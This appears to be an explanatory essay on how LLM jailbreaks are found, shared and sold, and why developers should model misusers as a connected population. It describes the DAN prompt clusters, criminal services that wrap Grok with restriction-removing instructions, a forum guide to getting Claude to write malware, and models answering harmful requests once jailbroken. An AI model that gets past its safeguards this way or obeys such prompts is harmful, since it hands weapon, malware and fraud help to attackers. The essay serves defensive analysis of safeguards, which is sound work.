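# Publicly shared jailbreaks and the case for modelling AI misusers as a population

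## What is a jailbreak, and what does it mean to assume an attacker?

A jailbreak, or bypass, is an input or a way of prompting that gets an AI model to give help its developer tried to block. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers fit them with misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop users from getting harmful help such as working instructions for a weapon. People who find a way past the safeguards often post it, so a malicious user with no skill at jailbreaking may use the best one published. Developers therefore need to decide whether to test a safeguard against one attacker of a given skill or against everyone who looks for, shares and uses jailbreaks.

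### Why a model refuses what it can answer

A language model learns from an enormous body of text in which the dangerous parts are not labelled. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes that a model trained on virology papers, for example, may be better at helping with potentially harmful biology. Developers can filter out such material before training, and this works against some capabilities. But filtering at that scale is expensive, filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful depends on context. Much of the knowledge is also useful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points to cybersecurity, where the same scan for weaknesses in a program can help a defender fix them or an attacker break in.

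So developers mostly leave the knowledge in and train the model to decline. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they rated well. The model learns a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, which is fuzzier than a written rule. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that training only approximates this boundary from examples. Better examples sharpen it, but no model generalises perfectly.

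A jailbreak keeps the aim of a harmful request but changes its form (the wording, the framing, the material around it) until the model no longer refuses. The model already had the knowledge needed to answer. Developers respond with adversarial training, collecting attacks that worked and training the model to handle them. As Bengio and colleagues note, this requires specific examples of failure, so the developer is usually behind the attackers.

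Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful requests to eight models, first plainly and then with known jailbreak techniques applied. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Even without a jailbreak, the models answered about one harmful request in nine. The three smaller models got worse by about 21 percentage points under attack, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers. With only eight models, it is hard to tell whether those three are robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

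A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, although organisations set the exact threshold differently. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few specific requests.

### The layers a request passes through

Refusal training is only one layer of defence. A company that hosts a model on its own computers, and lets users reach it through a website or a programming interface, can also check the model's inputs and outputs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of safeguards for an imaginary developer, and those used by real developers are broadly similar.

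The first check happens when the user opens an account, before they make any request. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe verifies users' identities, much as a bank does, so that someone who loses an account has trouble opening another.

The request then goes to an input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, and the developer has to choose which error to accept. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. They block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. This annoys legitimate users, but it also means that some jailbreaks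 only get a user help that falls within the margin and was unlikely to be dangerous anyway.

A request that passes the input classifier goes to the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the model answers, an output classifier checks the request and the answer together before the user sees anything. This gives the developer another chance to block a request that was well disguised but produced a plainly harmful answer.

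In the last, slower layer, the developer reviews logged conversations for patterns of misuse. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. The developer also trains the model and its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. This upkeep is needed because the other layers lose their effect as people develop new jailbreaks. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls such measures "maintenance safeguards".

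Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. How much protection it adds depends on whether the layers fail on different inputs. If three layers each miss one disguised request in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does when the same disguises fool every layer.

An open-weight model lacks nearly all of these protections. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, are in files that anyone can download and run. A company can host such a model behind classifiers and account checks, but nobody has to use that company's service. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules cannot apply to a model that everyone already has, and that the developer cannot control what goes into a private copy or comes out of it. Nor can the developer monitor or ban people who run their own copies, recall those copies, or make anybody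 install a fix. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a user with some skill can train it away. The most durable defence is to remove harmful material before training. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added afterwards, though it may impair some beneficial uses. For any harmful material the model did learn, somebody who can retrain it may not need a jailbreak at all.

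### What a red team measures

Developers and outside testers check whether safeguards hold by using a red team, a group assigned to attack a system so that its weaknesses can be found and measured. The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the system answers when a given jailbreak is used.

A jailbreak's success rate depends on how it was tested as well as on the model, though people often read it as a fact about the model alone. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the rate means little until the tester has said what counts as a success, which harmful requests are in the test, and under what conditions the attacker works. They critique a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had drawn 392 answers to each request and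 kept the most promising one, while the older method got a single answer.

A safeguard that stops almost every individual try can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, the result is 98%. A tester can therefore correctly report that the same safeguard almost always holds or almost always fails, depending on whether they count single tries or sets of 392. The models in that comparison are old, but the formula doesn't depend on the model. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had 10 attempts. Under the same formula, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that result.

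Results also depend on the grader, usually another AI model, which decides whether each answer was really harmful. Graders make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time. A grader that judges 80% of each system's answers correctly can still produce an average failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

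Another approach is to measure how much time or money an attacker spends before the first success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 study for the research organisation FAR.AI, tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each model. It estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A price is easier to interpret than a percentage because one can ask who would be willing to pay it, but it also depends on the attacker. When experts guided the choice of techniques, 385 out of 500 jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 63 out of 1,000 in the random search.

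Tests of Fable 5 show how much a result can depend on the choice of attacker. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation reported that the AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours. Timm and colleagues tried a few weeks later and failed. The two findings need not conflict, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that keep adjusting an attack in response to the target's replies, and Anthropic had strengthened a classifier between the two tests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) makes the same distinction: single-prompt jailbreaks fail more and more often, but attackers who adapt to refusals remain a credible threat.

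### One burglar, or burglars who exchange keys

All these numbers depend on an adversary model, the tester's stated assumptions about who attacks and with what skill, time, money and information. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers write these assumptions down. Maple and colleagues specify an attacker who sends one prompt, sees one answer, and knows nothing about how the system works inside. Clymer and colleagues describe their attacker more fully, as a novice or "lone wolf" with little or no experience in the harmful field and less than $30,000.

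The assumption is built into their method, which treats safeguards as a way of slowing the attacker down. Suppose a novice needs r answers from the model and could send Q requests a day to an unprotected version. Getting the answers would take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r), the time spent getting past them, which the developer estimates by timing a red team. The novice now needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. If 100 answers at 10 a day would have taken 10 days, and evasion takes another 30, the plan now takes 40 days and some people will give up.

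Everything then depends on E(r) and on who bears it. In a lone-attacker model, each attacker must find a bypass unaided and so bears all of E(r). With a population-level adversary, the tester instead treats everyone who searches for, shares or uses bypasses as one connected attacker. Somebody still has to do the searching, but for the novice E(r) may shrink to the time it takes to find and copy a post. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting their red team search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the dark web.

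A locksmith testing a lock also has to decide what kind of attacker to assume. Suppose he has fitted the same lock, opened by the same key, to every door in a town, and a burglar of ordinary skill hired to test it needs forty hours to open it. If every burglar in town works alone, that is a good result, because few of them will spend forty hours on a door. But if the burglars share keys, one who is more patient or more gifted than the rest can open the lock, cut a key and hand out copies, and the others then need about a minute each. The lock is no worse than before, but the forty-hour result is now of little use to the locksmith. He needs to know how long the best burglar in town would take, how easily the others can get a copy of the key, and how quickly all the locks can be changed.

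Anthropic uses the term "discoverability", and CNAS "diffusion", for how easily people other than the finder can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks gives the highest score for discoverability to a jailbreak that is already public, and zero to one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

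## Where are jailbreaks shared, and by whom?

How far a jailbreak spreads depends partly on what its finder shares. Often this is a finished prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot along with their own request. Some people instead describe a technique, which readers have to turn into working prompts themselves, and this takes patience and a feel for how models behave. Others release a tool that applies jailbreaks or runs a model without safeguards, which anyone who can install software can use. Some people keep the jailbreak and sell a service in which customers type a request and get an answer, perhaps without ever learning how the seller got past the safeguards.

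A novice can use a finished prompt or a paid service almost at once. Fewer people can use a described technique, but they can make new prompts with it and post them.

### What people posted in 2023

The most detailed count of public sharing covers ChatGPT's first year. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts, and two existing datasets.

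The researchers identified jailbreaks mostly by the sharers' own labels. They treated any post tagged "jailbreak" or "bypass" as a candidate, and took everything from forums and sites that existed only for jailbreaks. Two of them then checked the extracted prompts by hand. Of the 15,140 prompts they collected, 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks. Three people separately labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. A "jailbreak" in this collection is therefore a prompt that its poster presented as one, whether or not it worked. People commenting under the posts often discussed whether the prompts worked.

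The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only once. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that most sharers were amateurs. But 28 accounts (3.5%) kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each and supplying roughly 18% of the total. The most active, on Discord, posted 36 over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

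The study also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts posted by people who may never have met. The researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, linked the prompts that were close enough, and used a standard algorithm to find clusters in the resulting network. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters averaged two accounts, two sources and 42 days of activity. The 11 large clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The oldest and most widespread of these grew out of a prompt called DAN, for "do anything now".

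Shen and colleagues suspect that the large clusters grew because people reposted and varied the prompts that worked, while the rest disappeared. To measure how well the prompts worked, the researchers combined five from each large cluster with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules prohibit, and asked every question five times. Five of the prompts had an attack success rate above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

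The 0.95 is hard to interpret on its own because the 13 subjects ranged from malware to legal opinions and political lobbying, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. The questions about illegal activity are more informative. GPT-3.5 answered only 5% of those unaided, 52% with an average jailbreak from the large clusters, and all of them with the best one. So anyone who copied the right post in 2023 could get the leading models of the time to answer nearly anything. Those models are now long out of date, and most of the tested prompts had already stopped working on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

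Popularity was only a rough guide to a jailbreak's quality, which made it hard to choose the right post to copy. Among the 55 prompts from large clusters, 27% had a success rate above 0.95 on GPT-3.5, compared with 12% of a random sample of 129 prompts from small clusters. Some excellent jailbreaks that hardly anybody shared were mixed in with many poor ones, so a novice who tried them in random order would have wasted a lot of time.

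JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, let people upload jailbreaks and let registered users vote them up if they worked and down if they didn't. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that users could change their votes at any time and that the site listed prompts by net votes. If a developer patched a popular prompt, its score could fall as users noticed. A visitor who knew nothing about jailbreaking could start with the highest-ranked prompt, whereas an attacker working alone would have had to find out which prompts worked by trial and error. The voters didn't need to be skilled either, and most of them probably never found a jailbreak of their own.

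### How jailbreaks moved between platforms

In Shen and colleagues' data, jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-collecting websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest prompt in the DAN cluster appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. These are only the dates when a prompt first appeared in one of the 14 sources, so it may have circulated elsewhere earlier.

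Jailbreak sharing then moved mainly to websites. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together carried at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks, and in some months all of them. From September, websites carried more than 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute this to users who had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer the pair on a website, where visitors could use it without copying anything. They say the forums became a place to advertise these packages.

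One large cluster, which the researchers named "Anarchy", spread much more slowly. It took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found people asking one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. This is one cluster out of 11, and Shen and colleagues say only that the delay may have been intentional. That is plausible, since a jailbreak is likely to work for longer if the developer doesn't know about it.

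More recent counts are much smaller. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) monitored five platforms from January to May 2025 and found 198 distinct prompts. Discord supplied 43% of them, Reddit 31%, the code-sharing site GitHub 18% and security forums 8%. It also monitored X (formerly Twitter), but X doesn't appear in the breakdown, which is odd because some of the best-known jailbreakers post there. The percentages may reflect how the software collected posts as much as where people share jailbreaks.

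Gasmi and colleagues then tried each prompt on nine commercial models, in 71 altered versions that included translations, rewordings and encodings. Only 2% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.6% on the most resistant model to 4.1% on the least. Models had certainly become harder to jailbreak since 2023, but this figure isn't comparable with the one from Shen and colleagues, who tested mainly the prompts that had spread furthest. Many of the alterations may also have spoiled a prompt that worked in its original form. And an average over all the prompts in circulation is a poor guide to how often an attacker who can pick the best ones would succeed.

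### Hobbyists, public figures and firms

The people who posted the first jailbreaks of ChatGPT mostly seem to have done it for fun. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023. They included research scientists, students, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and enjoyment, along with some concern about the harm that badly protected models might do. They constantly borrowed from one another and were careful to give credit. One, who had written a widely read collection of examples, wanted to make clear that most of them were other people's work. Inie and colleagues call the activity a team effort, though nobody had organised it.

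None of the 28 interviewees expressed a wish to do harm, but Inie and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. They also note that they set out to study open sharing. They recruited the most active participants in public discussions, then asked them to suggest others. Their findings therefore apply to people who share jailbreaks openly and may not hold for people who keep them private.

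Since then some jailbreakers have become public figures. The best known goes by Pliny the Liberator and announces jailbreaks of new models on X, often very soon after release (within a few hours for GPT-4o in 2024). According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, anyone could copy and paste the GPT-4o prompt until OpenAI patched it.

In *Jailbreaking AGI*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Pliny and a collaborator called John V explain why they jailbreak models. Pliny speaks of "liberation". Both regard the safeguards on models as security theatre that makes the models less capable without making anyone safer, since openly available models are close behind and have no such protection. They think the real safety work has to happen outside the model. They also insist on publishing what they find. Pliny stayed out of a $30,000 contest that Anthropic ran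 to test its defences, amid complaints about how it was run and a demand that the data be open. John V co-founded a Discord server with 40,000 members, and both belong to BT6, a group of 28 hackers that vets recruits for skill and integrity.

These motives for posting a prompt have little to do with what happens to it afterwards. Most people on a server with 40,000 members are presumably there to read and try things out, since most accounts in the 2023 study posted one jailbreak and then stopped.

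Security firms also share jailbreaks, but more selectively. In July 2026, researchers at one such firm, Mindgard, showed a reporter a simple prompt that got Grok to produce sexual and violent images without asking for them outright. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the prompt had already worked on ChatGPT. A firm like Mindgard gets publicity from such a finding whether or not it publishes the prompt. Academics sometimes share more. Shen and colleagues released all the jailbreaks they had gathered so that developers and other researchers could test against them.

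### Selling answers instead of jailbreaks

Criminals began to build businesses on jailbreaks within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 services that sold malicious uses of language models, mostly for writing malware and phishing emails. Including free public projects, they counted 212 such applications in 2023 and recovered 182 different jailbreak prompts from them.

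Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services. Three used jailbreak prompts and five used what the researchers class as uncensored models, which have no safeguards to get past. Subscriptions cost about $65 to $199 a month, and one service, WormGPT, took in more than $28,000 in two months. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them. Buyers on the forums complained of the same thing, so an advertisement for a criminal AI service is weak evidence that the service exists.

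Kriminal, a more recent example, is a working service that its operators advertise as an AI with no restrictions. They charge between $12.99 and $99 a month, payable in cryptocurrency, and run it on the open web, where search engines can find it. They also claim that it is not a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model. For ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, researchers checked this claim by reading the code that the website sends to visitors' browsers. The code listed the companies whose services the operators rent, with xAI's Grok as the main engine for every chat. When the researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it answered that it was Grok 4, then printed the instructions that the service adds to every request to make the model drop its restrictions. ThreatDown is the business security arm of Malwarebytes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal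 is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), so it has products to sell against such threats, but the code is solid evidence.

Press reports slightly overstated what the chatbot's answer shows. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, stresses that two separate methods led to Grok. Both point to the same company, but the code lists versions of Grok 3 while the chatbot named Grok 4, and ThreatDown itself warns that operators can make a chatbot say whatever they like. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude, for long documents. As Todd notes, nothing else supports that link, and the code doesn't show how the operators got access to Claude.

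Nobody outside Kriminal knows how many people use it. Its operators claim more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both numbers are right, the average user has sent about eight messages, which seems more consistent with people trying it out than with regular criminal use.

Kriminal's customers don't have to find, copy or adapt a jailbreak prompt. When the prompt stops working, the operators have to replace it, and customers might notice only a few hours of poor service. This also weakens identity checks and bans, which would fall on the operators because the customers have no accounts with the model's developer. ThreatDown makes the related point that the hosting firm sees some traffic and the payment firm sees a payment, but neither sees the whole business.

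One member of a Russian-language crime forum, known as Trim, moved from sharing techniques towards offering a service. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), a report for the security company Cato Networks, describes the case. On 13 March 2026, Trim posted a free guide to six techniques for getting Claude Opus to write malware, and said the aim was to earn the forum's trust. Another member replied in detail to confirm that the methods worked. On 21 June, Trim returned with a tool that scans websites for weaknesses and uses Claude Opus 4.8 to work on the most serious ones. Trim offered it free to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help make money from it.

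Maor describes the tool as commercially deployed, but the report contains no sign of a paying customer, and most of the evidence is Trim's own posts, written to impress other criminals. Maor is also alarmed that Trim claimed to be using a leaked system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) from Claude Fable 5. Knowing those instructions could help an attacker plan, but it would not switch off the refusal training or the classifiers. The case is a good example of why a criminal might give a jailbreak away. Trim had nothing to sell in March, but the guide attracted an audience that Trim could sell to in June.

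Trim also told readers where to buy access to Claude for $4 through a resold API key, a code that lets a program use a model at the account holder's expense. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers offering such keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and forum members swapping prompt templates and lessons from their own attempts. Since January 2026, Sophos researchers have also seen more advertisements to hire people who are good at prompting, so a criminal who can't jailbreak a model can evidently try to hire someone who can.

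Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes this market as a jumble of repackaged commercial models, Telegram bots, prompt bundles and stolen accounts, many of them short-lived or fraudulent. WormGPT's creator shut the original down in August 2023, but other sellers have kept using the name for products that share no code with it. Rapid7 found that criminals at the cheap end of the market often just use free tools or stolen access to ordinary AI services.

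It can also be hard to tell a criminal tool from a legitimate one. The press has linked the chatbot Xanthorox to malware, but its maker says it is for security testing and forbids criminal use, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Buyers with bad intentions can still use its public documentation and video tutorials.

Some criminals don't bother with jailbreaks. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found skilled users explaining how to run uncensored open-weight models on one's own computer, for readers who didn't want to pay for a criminal service. One had posted a script that automated most of the process. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examined how attackers were using AI and found no sophisticated tricks. Usually the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. One attacker who met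 a refusal switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. For everyday cybercrime, then, a shared jailbreak may save less effort than the advertisements suggest. It should matter more for requests that developers guard closely against and that uncensored models can't answer well.

### What nobody has counted

All of these studies draw on places researchers could access. Shen and colleagues needed invitations to read the Discord servers, but anyone could find those invitations through a public directory. They would have missed a group that admitted only people its members knew, and the requests for secrecy in the Anarchy cluster suggest that some sharers would prefer such a group. Sophos likewise warns that some criminals stay off the forums and experiment on their own.

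*TeleHunt* (2026) identified 3,471 cybercriminal communities on the messaging service Telegram by following links from one group to the next. When a search like this has found nearly everything, most new leads point back to groups it has already seen. Few did here, so there were probably many more groups to find. The study sorted the groups into categories such as fraud tools, cyberattacks and stolen personal data, but it had no category for jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how many of the groups trade in jailbreaks.

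Private jailbreaks are even harder to measure, and the available data can make them look rarer than they are. Gasmi and colleagues scored their 198 prompts for risk from 0 to 100, and none got above 47. They suggest that severe jailbreaks are rare in community forums. But a third of the score depended on how widely a prompt had been taken up, so a dangerous one shared among three people would have scored low even if the researchers had found it. People who find a very powerful jailbreak may also choose not to post it. Some would report it to the developer, and others might sell it or save it. No published count separates these groups, and the only outsiders likely to see a private jailbreak in use are the model's developers, who can check their logs.

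## Why model attackers as a population instead of one at a time?

The case for modelling attackers as a population starts from the premise that many people search for bypasses, most of them without ill intent, and that some publish what they find. A malicious novice who comes across a published bypass can use it to get as much out of the model as the best searcher who publishes, without having that person's skill.

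Although their safety case is about lone novices, Clymer and colleagues note that once a model is released, a much larger pool of people can look for holes in its safeguards, and that people with no wish to misuse the model may share what they find.

Whether people publish the jailbreaks they find depends partly on what else they can do with them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that the alternatives are poor. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that unblock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only if the finder signs a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Many finders publish on X instead. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak,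 with screenshots that included step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Neither author is neutral, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But they are surely right that finders have less reason to keep quiet when the developer ignores them.

Someone who couldn't find a jailbreak could plausibly still use a published one, because finding and applying a jailbreak take different skills. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them made by experienced red-teamers, and turned each into a template, so that adding a new request was mechanical. However, the people adding the requests were researchers, and 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which would put off some novices. The calculation below therefore uses a separate number for how many novices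 could manage it.

A novice might even do better than the best single searcher, because different people find different tricks and a novice can try several. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 variants of one jailbreak method on three small open-weight models, using the same 100 harmful requests each time. On Mistral-7B, the average variant unblocked 16 requests and the best unblocked 81, but all 36 together unblocked all 100. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant unblocked 17 requests and all 36 together unblocked 43.

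These models are far weaker than the best-defended hosted ones. Counting any success out of 36 also gives the grader 36 chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, so the combined figures are probably somewhat too high. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a crowd posting varied jailbreaks can achieve more than its best member.

### The arithmetic of many searchers

Suppose that N people search for a bypass, that each has a chance p of finding one, and that each finder publishes with chance q. Any one searcher then makes a bypass public with probability pq, and doesn't with probability 1 − pq. If the searchers act independently, the chance that none of them makes a bypass public is (1 − pq)^N. The chance of at least one public bypass is therefore:

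1 − (1 − pq)^N

This is the same formula that gives a persistent attacker's chance of success over many tries, with people in place of tries.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured N or p for any real model. Suppose 50,000 people search for a bypass, each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding one, and everyone who finds one publishes it. On average, five people will publish a bypass, and the chance that at least one person does is 99.3%. Suppose also that there are 200 malicious novices, and 30% of them can use a public bypass. We would then expect about 60 to succeed, where success means only that the model gives them the help they asked for. If each novice had to work alone, with the same one in 10,000 chance of finding a bypass, the expected number of successes would be 200 ÷ 10,000, or 0.02.

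A red team that tested these novices one at a time would correctly report that each had almost no chance, but a developer who multiplied that chance by 200 to estimate the group's risk would be wrong by a factor of about 3,000.

The result depends on how many finders publish:

| Share of finders who publish (q) | Chance of a public bypass | Expected successes among 200 novices |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.3% | about 60 |
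| 1 in 10 | 39% | about 24 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | about 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | about 0.3 |
| None | 0% | 0.02 (from their own searching) |

The first tenfold cut in publishing reduces expected successes by a bit more than half, because most of the five expected publishers are redundant. Later cuts reduce them almost in proportion. In this example, a developer would have to keep about 99 in 100 finders from publishing to get the chance of a public bypass down to 5%.

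Real searchers also differ in skill, so p is an average. Ten experts who each had a 50% chance of finding a bypass would be more likely to find one than all 50,000 amateurs in the example. But if all ten have signed non-disclosure agreements, they add nothing to the chance of a public one, and amateurs who post what they find can matter more. The chance of a public bypass therefore depends partly on how willingness to publish varies with skill.

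The assumption that attackers work independently is shakier, because jailbreakers borrow from one another, as Inie and colleagues found in their interviews. If 50,000 attackers all try the same ideas, they are only as likely to succeed as a much smaller group working independently. But they may also build on one another's partial successes, which gives each a better chance than working alone. Borrowing could therefore make the population either more or less likely to succeed than the assumption implies.

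A more serious problem is that p is uncertain in a way that affects every searcher alike. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has no bypass these searchers could find, and that otherwise p is two in 10,000. The average p is still one in 10,000, but the chance of a public bypass falls from 99.3% to about 50%, because in half of cases there is nothing for anyone to find. The 99.3% figure therefore applies if p really is one in 10,000, and a developer who is unsure about p should expect a less extreme figure.

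For the requests that matter most, N is also smaller than the total number of hobbyists. Someone who gets a chatbot to swear has not necessarily found a way to get help with a pathogen. Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that a jailbreak for biological misuse took experts about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A realistic calculation would count only the people whose bypasses would also work for the malicious novice's request.

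### None or dozens

When one finder in ten publishes, an average of 24 novices succeed in the example, but the actual number would almost never be close to that. In 61% of cases nobody publishes a bypass, and almost certainly none of the 200 novices succeeds. In the other 39% somebody does, and usually between 47 and 73 novices succeed. The novices' results are correlated because they all depend on whether the same bypass becomes public.

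If novices succeeded or failed independently with the same average, each would have about a 12% chance of success. The number of successes would nearly always fall between 15 and 33, and the chance of none would be below one in ten billion.

This affects what a developer should conclude from a record of no successful misuse. Suppose a developer releases three models in turn, each with a 39% chance of a public bypass. There is a 22% chance that no bypass appears for any of them. If novices succeeded independently at the average rate, three releases without a success would show that the estimate was far too high. If their successes are correlated, three such releases are only mildly reassuring, and the fourth could still bring 60 successes at once.

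Expected harm can't show whether attempts are connected, because averages add up the same way in either case. Clymer and colleagues set their safety threshold in terms of expected harm and assume that attempts are independent. With the right probabilities, their method could get the average right and still not show that the cases may arrive together. The timing matters because a team that reviews suspicious accounts can probably handle 24 serious cases spread over several years more easily than 60 in a month.

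The correlation may also extend across companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave discuss jailbreaks that work on several developers' models, and complain that non-disclosure agreements make it unclear whether someone who finds one may warn a second developer. Such a jailbreak could defeat several companies' safeguards at once, even if each company had estimated its own risk correctly.

### What happened with software flaws

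Computer security experts have worried about this pattern for decades. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, explains it in *Class Breaks*, a 2017 essay on Schneier on Security. A class break is a flaw that defeats every system of a given type. For example, someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may be able to make a card that opens every door. That person can also automate the attack and pass it to people "without the skill".

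Schneier compares ordinary break-ins to house fires, which strike different homes over a year, and class breaks to floods, which hit the whole town or nobody. Insurers can cover both, but the risks are inherently different. Unlike floods, attackers study defences and look for the weakest place.

Schneier's newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001) had already described how a flaw becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it, whether the news spreads among security researchers or criminals.

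In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001), a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to work out when news of how to beat a defence matters. He asked how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each try, and how easily they can tell others. A hidden pit works well against a single trespasser but badly against trespassers who come every night and tell their friends where to step. Swire gave the everyday example of video games, where one player figures out how to pass a hard level and posts instructions that let thousands of others pass it.

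Swire also noticed that some defences still work despite this kind of sharing. An intruder learns where a pit is by falling into it, but learns nothing by walking past a hidden camera. Similarly, someone who posts a jailbreak for a hosted model can report that the model answered, but may not know whether the developer flagged the conversation for later review. The post therefore gives other users good evidence that the jailbreak gets past refusals and classifiers, but little evidence that it is safe to use. Testers who assume a population-level adversary should expect sharing to weaken the visible defences most.

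The security experts Swire interviewed were less alarmed than the theory might suggest. They said knowledge of an attack often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies" who followed someone else's instructions and didn't know how to fix a step that failed. Swire called for systematic research on how fast attacks spread, because the interviews were the only evidence available.

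A decade later, in *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied data from 11 million computers running Symantec's anti-virus software. They started with publicly known flaws in Windows and Windows programs, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched four years of download records for the first appearance of those files. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. For 15 of the 18, attacks before disclosure reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

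The number of distinct malicious files that used these flaws also rose at least 183-fold. Bilge and Dumitras think attackers more likely built proven exploits into other malware than repackaged the same files. That is close to what the population argument predicts, which is that a technique used quietly by a few attackers will be used by many more once it is public.

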